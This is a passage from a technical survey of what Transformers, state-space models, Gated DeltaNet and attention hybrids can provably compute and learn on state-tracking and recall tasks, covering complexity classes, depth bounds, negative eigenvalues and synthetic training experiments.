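Each level includes those above it in the table. Parity belongs to the self-reference level, because each 1 changes x to x + 1 and the counter wraps around at two. The level above is limited to "aperiodic" tasks, in which repeating the same update eventually stops changing the state, as when a program writes 4 to a variable several times. Parity isn't aperiodic, because repeated 1s keep switching the state between odd and even.

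The number of objects can also change the level. Rearrangements of four objects reduce to counters that wrap around at two and three, so tracking swaps of four objects is at the same level as parity. The smallest number of objects for which this reduction fails is five.

The Transformer's place in the table depends on numerical precision. With fixed precision, a head can detect whether a particular token has occurred anywhere, which is enough for constants. Some ways of rounding sums also allow certain overwriting tasks. Finding the most recent write is harder because the head must give later positions more weight than earlier ones. With logarithmic precision, the model can do this by giving each position a distinct small bonus that increases with position. A fixed number of bits cannot represent enough different bonus values for long texts.

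Soft-attention Transformers cannot do some overwriting tasks even with mixed precision, which allows more exact arithmetic inside the attention sum but keeps a fixed number of bits elsewhere. This matters for the case against Transformers because theorists often use this kind of model to predict which tasks Transformers will learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. If the model is right, Transformers have trouble even with tasks simpler than parity, in which a program overwrites variables.

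The paper proves that, with logarithmic precision, Transformers with averaging hard attention, which averages the positions that tie for the highest score, can do every task at the self-reference level, including parity. For a counter that wraps around at a prime number, eight layers are enough. The model counts how often each value has occurred and then, as in Chiang and Cholak's construction, looks up the position whose number equals the count. Earlier layers have stored that number's remainder there. It is unknown whether ordinary soft attention can also do every task at this level. The recurrent model Gated DeltaNet can reach all four levels with negative eigenvalues, even at fixed precision.

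The division between overwriting and self-reference is also a division in sensitivity, the property that makes parity difficult. Sensitivity grows more slowly than input length in aperiodic tasks, and in proportion to it in all others. To see which kind real code resembles, the paper measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions with known inputs and outputs. It counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the result. Many programs had very high sensitivity, and many had very low sensitivity.

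The paper treats this as evidence that periodic tracking matters for real code. The inference is fairly weak, because the mathematical result concerns how sensitivity grows with length. A short calculation in which every line affects the result will also score high, and a Transformer may have plenty of depth to compute it.

### How depth changes the limit

The TC0 theorem holds the number of layers fixed while the text grows without limit. The restriction weakens quickly if the number of layers can grow too. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how many layers a Transformer needs to follow an automaton, a system with finitely many states. They call a solution a "shortcut" if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of updates.

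They proved that a shortcut always exists with depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of updates. Each layer merges neighbouring updates, as in the pairing scheme for parity, and the merging doesn't depend on where any object is.

Merging in pairs also keeps the model to a reasonable size. Suppose instead that ten layers each processed ten swaps at once, to cover 100 swaps. Five objects allow ten different swaps, so a layer that stored the result of every possible sequence of ten would need a table with ten billion entries. A table for merging two rearrangements needs at most 120 × 120, or 14,400, entries.

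Liu and colleagues showed that depth can stay fixed at all lengths for the first three levels of the hierarchy, but their general construction needs feed-forward networks whose width grows with the input and becomes very large as the number of states increases. Parity needs only one layer because the feed-forward network is allowed to grow. For tasks that require rearranging five objects, they proved that no shortcut of fixed depth and reasonable width exists unless TC0 equals NC1.

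Some tasks have shortcuts that need far fewer layers. For example, two layers are enough to track a walker on a line of squares with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. This holds for any number of squares and steps, so the number of updates is a poor guide to the depth a task needs.

These constructions use different weights for each input length and leave out parts of the standard Transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both weaknesses. They designed a model with one set of weights that repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then applies nine final layers. If the layers may all differ, as in an ordinary Transformer, the number needed for an input of length n is

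$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 64 tokens, log₂ n is 6, so the construction takes 29 layers, and for 128 tokens it takes 33. A model with 32 layers, a common number in smaller language models, can therefore handle any task in the hierarchy for inputs of up to 64 tokens. The paper's introduction gives 107 tokens because it leaves out the rounding. With 80 layers the limit rises to 262,144 tokens, because every four extra layers double it.

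Merrill and Sabharwal also trained Transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A5, a task much like composing swaps but limited to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained each model on 100 million sequences. For each number of layers d, they recorded the longest sequence length n at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The results closely followed d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

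| Layers | One update per layer | Guaranteed by the construction | Fitted to trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 24 | 16 | 313 |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | about 1,000 (extrapolated) |
| 80 | 80 | 262,144 | far outside the tested range |

The trained models handled much longer sequences than the construction guarantees at the same depth. The construction shows that a certain number of layers is enough, but fewer may also work. Each time the sequence length doubled, the trained models needed about 4.8 more layers, slightly more than the 4 in the construction.

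Making a model wider helped far less. Each doubling of a six-layer model's width added about seven tokens to the length it could handle. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width in the hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer models, which had a width of 512. This fits the theory, since a model of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

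### States that end up too deep

Mozer and colleagues accept that logarithmic depth is enough for these tasks, but object that the proof shows only that a solution exists, not that training will find it. The A5 experiments partly answer this objection by showing that training can find solutions of about the predicted depth, at least when the model is given the correct state after every update, which ordinary text rarely provides.

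They also object that even if a Transformer has enough layers to work out a state, the result appears only in an upper layer, and the lower layers cannot use it when they process later tokens. In one of their examples, Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first interpreted this as a river bank, then wrote that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there.

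Mozer and colleagues connect this error to a study by Lepori and colleagues of Gemma 2, a smaller, nine-billion-parameter Google model. The model's lower layers represented "bank" as a mix of both meanings, and only its deeper layers resolved the word to mean a river bank. When the model processed a later question about a cash machine, its lower layers had no access to the resolved meaning and could default to the usual association between banks and money.

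The example shows that depth can cause errors after only two steps of inference, far short of the limits in the proofs. It doesn't show that Transformers can't do the task, since the upper layers can still use the resolved meaning, and Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this error much less often. Repeating the same layers adds depth but doesn't remove the problem they describe, because each new state still has to be in a higher layer than the previous one.

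### How much depends on the conjecture

Whether TC0 and NC1 differ was apparently still an open question in November 2026, when the StateBench paper treated it as a conjecture. Its status is less secure than it would have seemed a year earlier, because AI systems settled several famous questions about computation that autumn. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, differ, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

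So one long-standing conjecture was false and the other was true. Neither result decides whether TC0 equals NC1. The first result is an algorithm for a different problem, and the second is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, not the logic circuits that define TC0 and NC1.

Proving that the classes differ would make the limit on Transformers unconditional, but might not give the length at which a particular model must fail. Proving them equal would remove the argument for the limit, but that proof would not show that ordinary Transformers can compose swaps. Lance Fortnow similarly says of the October result, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that statements researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

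Merrill and colleagues describe a result showing that a Transformer with averaging hard attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if it may add blank tokens to its input. If the classes were equal, some Transformer of fixed depth could compose swaps at every length, given enough blank tokens. The number needed might be impractically large. If it grew as the cube of the input length, for example, an input of 1,000 tokens would need a billion blank tokens.

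Failed training runs do little to support the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggested that if a Transformer generalised perfectly on a task thought to lie outside TC0, this would hint that the task is actually in TC0. But failure to learn a task doesn't imply that it lies outside TC0, because Transformers also fail to learn parity, which is certainly in TC0.

For text of limited length, the number of layers matters more than the conjecture. By the 2025 formula, a transformer with 85 layers can track swaps over about a million tokens. This estimate assumes idealised attention, which selects the highest-scoring positions exactly, and numerical precision that grows with the input. It also assumes that the layers are used for nothing else, whereas a language model needs the same layers for grammar, facts and everything else that helps it predict the next token.

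## Proofs about recurrent and hybrid models

A classical recurrent network can track swaps of five objects with a single layer. Its state only has to represent which of the 120 arrangements is current, and its nonlinear update function f can work like a table that gives the next arrangement for every combination of arrangement and swap. The same table works for any number of swaps, but the network has to apply it one token at a time. Linear RNNs can process tokens in parallel during training. They differ widely in what they can track, and some of the best known do no better than Transformers.

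### Why S4 and Mamba cannot follow swaps

S4 and Mamba belong to a family called state-space models. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues write the family's update as

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t$$

The vector h_t is the state, the matrix A_t determines what happens to the old state, and B_t determines how the new input enters. Substituting the formula into itself removes the recurrence:

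$$h_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big(A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\big)B_jx_j$$

Each input contributes a separate term, multiplied by all the matrices that come after it. A computer can calculate these terms in parallel if it can calculate the matrix products in parallel.

S4 multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step, so the product over several steps is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and the matrix products reduce to products of ordinary numbers. Merrill and colleagues proved that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product when the numbers have logarithmic precision. With a fixed number of layers, both designs therefore stay within TC0, as Transformers do. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither design can compose swaps of five objects for sequences of every length.

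Mamba's diagonal multipliers cannot represent swaps, because the order of two swaps can change the result, while multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as multiplying in the opposite order. Input order still affects Mamba's state, because an early input passes through more multipliers than a late one.

An earlier paper on state-space models had argued that they could simulate any recurrent network. Merrill and colleagues explain that this argument allowed an unlimited number of layers. They also found that a small change removes the limit at fixed depth, if the matrix can depend on the input and doesn't have to be diagonal. The matrix can then rearrange the entries of the state, and the order of multiplication matters, as it does for swaps. Training can still run in parallel, because a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, as in the pairing scheme for parity. The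 drawback is the extra computation, since multiplying two full 100 × 100 matrices by the usual method takes a million multiplications, compared with 100 for diagonal ones.

### Gated DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) uses matrices that are not diagonal but have a simple enough form to keep the cost down. Apart from a difference in notation, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives its update as

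$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\big)+\beta_t v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

The state S is a matrix that stores values under keys. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the key k_t has length 1. Multiplying S by a key retrieves the value stored under it. If α and β are both 1, the first term erases the value stored under k_t and the second writes v_t in its place. Values under perpendicular keys don't change. A program that sets x to 4 and later to 2 needs this operation. An α below 1 makes all the stored values fade.

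The matrix in brackets multiplies the part of the state along k_t by 1 − β and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1. In the original GDN, β lies between 0 and 1, so an update can shrink or erase the part along k_t but cannot reverse its sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2025) allows β to go up to 2, so the multiplier can reach −1.

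In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues illustrate the effect with the key (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1 and β = 2, the matrix in brackets becomes

$$I-kk^{\top}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix replaces both entries of a pair with their average, and the second swaps them. The updates below start from the pair (1, 0), with α = 1 and nothing new written.

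| β | Multiplier 1 − β | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| 2 | −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

To compute parity, a GDN head can represent even as (1, 0) and odd as (0, 1). It uses β = 2 for every 1, which swaps the two entries, and β = 0 for every 0, which leaves them unchanged. The string 10110100 has four 1s, so the entries swap four times and return to (1, 0). If β were 1 for every 1 instead, the first 1 would turn the pair into (0.5, 0.5), from which the starting state can't be recovered.

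The swap has to be almost exact if the string is long. Each 1 multiplies the difference between the two entries by 1 − β, so with β = 1.9 only about 0.5% of the difference is left after 50 ones. *Olmo Hybrid* defines α as strictly below 1 and the doubled β as strictly below 2. A real layer can therefore approach a perfect swap but reaches one only if rounding brings α to 1 and β to 2.

The same method works for five objects. To swap the first and third, the head uses the key (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2 with β = 2, which exchanges those two entries and leaves the other three unchanged. One head can therefore track any series of swaps once it has loaded the starting arrangement. The more general proof that places GDN at the top of the StateBench hierarchy relies on a fixed prefix before the input.

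### Parity through rounding

The StateBench paper proves that, with rounding, GDN without negative eigenvalues can do every aperiodic task, such as remembering the last value written, and some periodic ones, including parity on a string of ones. According to the paper, Grazzi and colleagues had earlier proved that no linear RNN can recognise parity if all its eigenvalues are zero or positive, but their proof assumed exact multiplication.

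One of its constructions rounds every product to two decimal places. With the key (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, the update matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the state is (0.12, 0.15). The products for the first entry are 0.0432 and 0.072, which round to 0.04 and 0.07, giving 0.11. The products for the second entry round to 0.06 and 0.10, giving 0.16. Applying the matrix to (0.11, 0.16) with the same rounding gives (0.12, 0.15) again, so the state alternates between two values even though the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. In exact arithmetic, the first update would give (0.1152, 0.1536), and further updates would not change it.

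The alternation disappears if the computer adds the two products first and rounds only the sum, because (0.12, 0.15) then maps to itself. Graphics processors commonly add products at higher precision before rounding, so the construction is weak evidence about what GDN layers do in practice. But it does show that the earlier impossibility result depends on the arithmetic it assumes. What GDN can compute without negative eigenvalues is still an open question, including whether it can do every task at the self-reference level.

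A linear RNN can also produce exactly periodic behaviour without negative eigenvalues. The paper gives an example, more general than GDN, that processes alternating a's and b's. On an a it changes the pair (x, y) to (x + y, y), and on a b it changes (x, y) to (x, y − x). The matrix for each update has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but together the two act as a rotation that returns the state to its starting point after six repetitions of ab. The computation uses only small whole numbers and no rounding. GDN cannot implement these updates directly because neither matrix has the form that GDN's update requires.

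### The limit on recall

Negative eigenvalues do not enlarge a recurrent model's state, and the size of the state limits recall. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this limit without relying on any conjecture, by splitting the input between two people. Alice has a list of N bits, and Bob has the number of a position in that list. Alice runs the model over her list and sends Bob the final state. Bob continues from that state, runs the model on his position number, and reads off the bit at that position.

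If the state consists of m numbers with p bits each, Alice has sent mp bits. Those bits must distinguish all 2^N possible lists, since Bob could have asked about any position, and therefore

$$mp\ge N$$

The proof holds for any update function, so it covers LSTMs, Mamba and GDN. Copying has the same limit, because the state after reading the original string must determine the whole copy. Merrill and colleagues credit Jelassi and colleagues (2024) with this kind of result for copying and recall. Wen and colleagues (2025) describe retrieval from the input as the key bottleneck for recurrent models.

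Unlike the limits on Transformers, this one barely weakens if the model may make mistakes. A standard information-theory calculation shows that a state that gives the right answer 90% of the time for every position must still hold at least 0.53 bits for each random bit in the list. The order of the input matters more. If the position number came first, the model would only have to count up to that position and store one bit. But a reader of a long document often learns what to look for only at the end.

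The bound leaves a real model room to store many tokens. One GDN layer in *Olmo Hybrid* has about 553,000 numbers in its state. At 16 bits each, they could in principle hold 8.8 million bits, enough for roughly 530,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The layer stores information much less efficiently than that. A head can retrieve values without interference only if their keys are perpendicular, and because this layer's keys have 96 dimensions, at most 96 of them can be perpendicular to one another. Beyond that, writing under a new key disturbs values stored under old ones. A recurrent model can therefore fail at recall long before its state reaches its capacity in bits.

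A Transformer passes the test because its memory grows with the input. Bhattamishra and colleagues constructed a one-layer Transformer for the lookup task whose width grows only with the logarithm of N. It gives each position a vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the others. The query matches the requested position with a score of at least 3η/4 and every other position with a score of at most η/4, where η is a scaling factor. The right position receives at least three quarters of the attention if

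$$\eta\ge 2\ln(3N)$$

This is 16 for a thousand positions and 30 for a million. By contrast, a recurrent model needs at least 62,500 numbers of 16 bits each in its state to look up one bit among a million.

A Transformer keeps a vector for every token, so one could call the comparison unfair. Bhattamishra and colleagues reply that researchers normally compare language models with equal numbers of parameters, and by that measure the difference is real. It also appears in other tasks: two-layer Transformers of logarithmic size can check whether two strings are identical, or find the earlier example closest to a new one, while recurrent models need a state that grows in proportion to the length. For identical strings, the gap exists only if the model must never make a mistake, because a recurrent model could store a short random fingerprint of the first string and almost always be right.

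The same paper also proves an advantage for recurrent networks. A recurrent network of constant size can check brackets nested to a limited depth, but a one-layer Transformer needs a size that grows in proportion to the input length. The proof does not cover Transformers with more layers.

### Subquadratic models and the refutation of SETH

A broader claim against alternatives to attention concerns time rather than memory. Attention takes quadratic time, and Alman and Yu (2024) argued in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* that any substantially faster model, whatever its architecture, must fail at some tasks that a Transformer can do.

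Their main task is to find the most similar or least similar pair among n documents. Each document becomes a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains, and the similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their lists. They proved that a single attention unit, with small feed-forward networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair is more or less similar than a given threshold. They also proved that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can find such a pair in time n^(2−ε) for any positive ε.

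SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of clauses with at most k terms each. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2^n steps. Under SETH, no method reduces this exponent by a fixed factor for all k, because for every positive ε there is some k for which k-SAT takes at least about 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

The usual proof linking the two problems starts by splitting the k-SAT formula's variables in half. With 40 variables, each half has 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. For each setting, we write a list with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied and a 0 for every other clause. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their lists have no 1 in the same place. Comparing all the pairs takes about 2^40 steps, as many as trying every setting of all 40 variables. A much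 faster way to search pairs would therefore solve k-SAT faster than SETH allows.

The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 also beats the SETH bound. According to Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, its running time for any fixed k is at most some power of the combined number of variables and clauses, multiplied by

$$2^{\,c\,n\,(\log\log n)/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

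Here n is the number of variables and c is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so SETH is false. A fast search for similar documents would therefore no longer contradict anything known about k-SAT. This removes the support for Alman and Yu's lower bounds and for a consequence they drew from them, that no algorithm can evaluate attention in subquadratic time.

The refutation does not supply a faster search for similar documents, because the link only turns a fast pair search into a fast k-SAT algorithm, not the reverse. The new algorithm also has no practical effect on k-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

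Part of Alman and Yu's argument could rest on a different assumption. Two documents with no keyword in common have a similarity of zero, so finding the least similar pair also shows whether such a pair exists. If that simpler problem, called orthogonal vectors, takes quadratic time, so does finding the least similar pair. But that assumption would be another unproved conjecture, and one reason to believe it was that SETH implied it. Alman and Yu's construction for attention still holds because it needs no conjecture.

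For models with a fixed-size state, counting bits gives much the same conclusion without relying on a conjecture. Suppose a model has read n different documents, chosen from 2n possibilities, and must decide whether the next one is an exact duplicate. Its state must distinguish every possible selection, which takes about 1,994 bits for n = 1,000 and nearly 2n bits in general. A recurrent model of fixed size therefore cannot find the most similar pair in a long enough collection. This argument doesn't apply to a subquadratic model whose memory grows with the input, such as one that stores every token but compares only selected pairs. No one has yet proved that such a model must fail.

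### What a hybrid can do that neither part can

A hybrid can use recurrent layers for state tracking and attention for recall. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues study state-based recall, a task that needs both. The input is a list of bits, five variables that each hold a position in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The model must output the bit at the position the first variable holds after the swaps.

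For example, let the list be 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, with positions numbered from zero. Suppose a = 3, b = 6 and c = 1, and the program swaps a with c and then b with c. After both swaps, a is 1, so the answer is the bit at position 1, which is 1. Real programs do something similar whenever they change a variable and then use it to look up an item in a list.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and GDN with negative eigenvalues can solve the task at every length. It can do so with the layers in either order:

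- If GDN comes first, it follows the five positions through the swaps, and attention then looks up the bit at the final position.
- If attention comes first, it looks up the bits at all five original positions, and GDN then moves those five bits through the swaps.

Neither attention layers nor recurrent layers can solve the task alone. When the list is a 1 followed by zeros, solving it means determining whether the swaps leave the first variable with the position of the 1. A fixed-depth Transformer cannot do this if TC0 and NC1 differ, as is conjectured. When there are no swaps, the task becomes ordinary recall, which a recurrent model with a small state cannot do, whether or not the conjecture holds.

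The separation is partly built into the task, since a model that cannot solve one of two problems cannot solve their combination. A second, more surprising theorem shows that hybrids can solve every problem in NC1 when enough blank tokens are added to the input, while padded Transformers stay within TC0. One such problem is evaluating a nested formula of trues and falses, which doesn't obviously split into a tracking part and a recall part. The proof uses Barrington's method of turning a formula into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Attention layers write this sequence on the blank tokens, and GDN layers carry it out. Whether hybrids can evaluate such formulas without the blank tokens is an open question.

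Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proved a separation that does not depend on any conjecture. The model reads n bits and then a position, and must output the bit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. For 10110100 and position 3, the answer is 1, because the third bit is 1 and the number of ones is even. A hybrid with one GDN layer and two attention layers can do this at fixed precision and with width that grows logarithmically with the input length.

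Attention alone fails because a Transformer with fixed precision provably cannot compute parity unless it writes out intermediate steps. The number of steps must grow at least as fast as some power of the input length. GDN alone fails because it has too little memory. At most two strings of n bits give the same answers at all n positions, so the state must distinguish at least 2^(n−1) cases, which takes at least n − 1 bits. Writing out steps after the question doesn't help a pure GDN model, because the state has already lost the information.

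Steifer avoids the conjecture by making a stronger assumption about precision. If the number of bits of precision may grow with the logarithm of the string's length, Transformers can compute parity and the argument no longer applies. The hybrid also relies on rounding. Steifer modelled it on Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, whose GDN layers have no negative eigenvalues, so Steifer had to write each bit of the string as two tokens for rounding to produce the alternation. With negative eigenvalues, one token per bit would be enough.

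Adding attention to GDN with negative eigenvalues does not let it do more finite tracking tasks, since the StateBench paper already places GDN at the top of the hierarchy for those tasks. Attention helps on tasks that also require recall. Hybrids of fixed depth can still only solve problems in PNC1, a class that contains NC1 and also includes evaluating formulas over whole numbers. Olmo Hybrid alternates between the two kinds of layer many times, with three GDN layers for each attention layer. State-based recall needs only one change of layer type, and nobody has yet shown whether further changes make a hybrid more expressive.

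## Experiments that train models on synthetic tasks

Proofs show that weights that compute parity exist, but not that training will find them. To find out whether it does, researchers train small networks from scratch on a single task and then test them, usually on inputs longer than any in the training data. Since 2020, recurrent networks have done much better than Transformers in most such experiments on state tracking. Some recurrent designs lack this advantage, and Transformers do better on recall tasks.

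### Early results on formal languages and counting

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, and a regular language is one that a machine with finitely many states can check. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained small Transformers and LSTMs on 27 formal languages. For most of these, the training set had 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. After each symbol, the model had to predict every symbol that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

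On parity, the Transformer got 68.7% of strings right at the training lengths and none at longer lengths. The LSTM got every string right at both. On a simpler language, strings of a's whose length is even, the Transformer scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% beyond them, apparently because it had memorised which position codes marked even positions. When the researchers removed the connections that let position codes bypass the attention layer, its score at the training lengths fell to 1.3%. With a position code that alternates between +1 and −1, the Transformer solved the task at all tested lengths, but with the same code it scored zero on strings whose length must be a multiple of four.

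Transformers did well on several languages that require unbounded counting, such as strings of n a's, then n b's, then n c's. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols from this language, a small Transformer without position codes scored 100%, compared with 97.8% for the LSTM. For a language with two kinds of bracket, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that a trained model's attention output had a correlation of 0.99 with the nesting depth divided by the length. This ratio is enough to tell whether any brackets are still open, but not whether a count is odd.

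*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger study, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states, context-free tasks need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape that the machine can read and write at any point. The researchers trained the models on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Each score is the best from ten random starts and several settings, including five kinds of positional encoding for the Transformer.

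| Task | Memory needed | Guessing | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | fixed | 50% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Arithmetic that wraps around | fixed | 20% | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |
| Steps around a circle | fixed | 20% | 100% | 100% | 61.9% |
| Reversing a string | stack | 50% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Duplicating a string | tape | 50% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% |
| Sorting symbols | tape | 20% | 27.9% | 99.3% | 91.9% |

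The simple RNN and the LSTM solved all the regular tasks. On tasks above the regular level, they did about as badly as the Transformer, except that both the LSTM and the Transformer could sort, which only requires counting each symbol. An RNN with an added tape duplicated strings perfectly.

The Transformer's failure to duplicate strings is surprising, because attention should be good at looking up earlier symbols. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the failure came from the positional encodings, which take values on long inputs that did not occur in training. In a Transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activations looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. Some of the Transformer's low scores may therefore reflect unfamiliar positions more than an inability to track state.

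Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, designed a counting experiment to remove this problem. They shifted the position numbers by a random amount, so training covered all the position codes. They also started each count from a random number, so the model saw every number word without seeing a long count. A model that has learned to count to 50 and knows that 51 follows 50 should then be able to count 51 objects.

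No position code worked for all three counting tasks. Among Transformers with one, two or four layers, only a four-layer model with rotary position codes, the kind most language models use, came close to perfect on longer counts. It scored 98.9%, while models with the other codes scored between 46% and 84%. When the count wrapped around at ten, the same rotary model scored 11.8%, while models with two of the other codes scored 100%. When the task was to keep separate counts of several symbols, the rotary model scored 52.5%, while a model with no position codes scored 100%.

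Chang and Bisk found that simple RNNs and LSTMs succeeded on every task they were given. Newer recurrent designs that can train in parallel, including S4, Mamba and RWKV, did worse. This agrees with the proofs about S4 and Mamba, and it weakens any argument that generalizes from the success of LSTMs to all recurrent models.

### Why training misses solutions that exist

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its loss. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. Many routes lead to a good solution at the bottom of a wide valley, and a small error in the weights there does little harm. A solution at the bottom of a narrow hole is much harder to find, and a small error in the weights can raise the loss sharply.

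In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin prove that parity solutions are of the narrow kind when inputs are long. They measure how sharp a solution is by changing the weights slightly and observing how much the output moves:

$$S_{\rho,n}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_{\theta}(x)\big)^2$$

Here θ is the list of weights, Δ is a random change of size ρ, x is a random string of n bits and T is the model's output, which is +1 or −1 for a model that computes parity exactly. For a model with outputs of this form that computes a function f, and whose vectors are long compared with its number of layers, they prove that

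$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{n}-\delta$$

The term δ shrinks exponentially as the model's vectors get longer. The average sensitivity of parity is n, so the bound is close to 1. A model that output zero for every string would move by exactly 1 on this measure. The average sensitivity of majority grows only as the square root of n, so its bound falls to zero and the theorem predicts no difficulty.

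Any change to the weights of an exact solution, however small, makes the model fail on long enough strings. Training never reaches a solution exactly, so a model can be right at every length it trained on and still fail on longer strings, even when the solution it approaches would work at all lengths.

Chiang and Cholak's hand-built model is fragile because its final score is tiny. For 1,000 bits the score is at most 0.000002, and layer normalisation has to magnify it into a confident answer. If a small change in the weights shifts the score by 0.0001, the error is at least 50 times as large as the score itself. Hahn and Rofin show that every Transformer that computes a highly sensitive function has a similar problem, because random changes to the weights reduce the magnification it depends on.

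They tested the prediction by training Transformers on fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly dropped. The claim that Transformers cannot learn parity is therefore too strong, since some learned it at a single short length.

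The theorem describes the loss landscape, not how training moves through it, so it implies that training is likely to fail but doesn't prove that it will. It also applies only to Transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. Language models use causal masking, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to them.

### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

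Researchers also try to predict length generalisation by writing tasks as programs. C-RASP is a small programming language designed around operations that soft attention does well. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add and compare the counts. For example, a program for majority only has to compare the number of ones with the number of zeros. The working hypothesis is that Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and fail on tasks that don't.

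According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, C-RASP has exactly the same expressive power as soft-attention Transformers with mixed precision, so it can express constants but only part of overwriting. It cannot express parity or any other count that wraps around. It has trouble finding the latest write because it cannot compare counts made at different positions.

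This fits many of the experimental results. Transformers generalized to longer strings on the languages tested in 2020 that only require comparing counts, but they failed on parity and wrap-around arithmetic. However, the existence of a C-RASP program for a language doesn't guarantee that Transformers will generalize to longer strings. C-RASP can check brackets nested at most two deep by verifying that the number of open brackets stays between zero and two. Bhattamishra and colleagues' Transformers got 74.6% of such strings right at the training lengths, but only 3.1% at longer lengths.

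The set-up was part of the reason. When a string begins with several opening brackets, a model without position codes computes the same average after one bracket as after three. With position codes, the model could learn the task, but longer strings contained codes it had not seen in training. A start token would have helped, since its share of the average shrinks as the string grows. C-RASP is therefore a more reliable guide to what Transformers will fail at than to what they will learn.

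### How many examples each architecture needs

Most of these tests use inputs longer than those in the training data, and a developer could respond by training on longer inputs. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, therefore tested models at the same lengths they were trained on and measured how many training examples the models needed. Their main task was addition modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The full study took more than 200,000 training runs.

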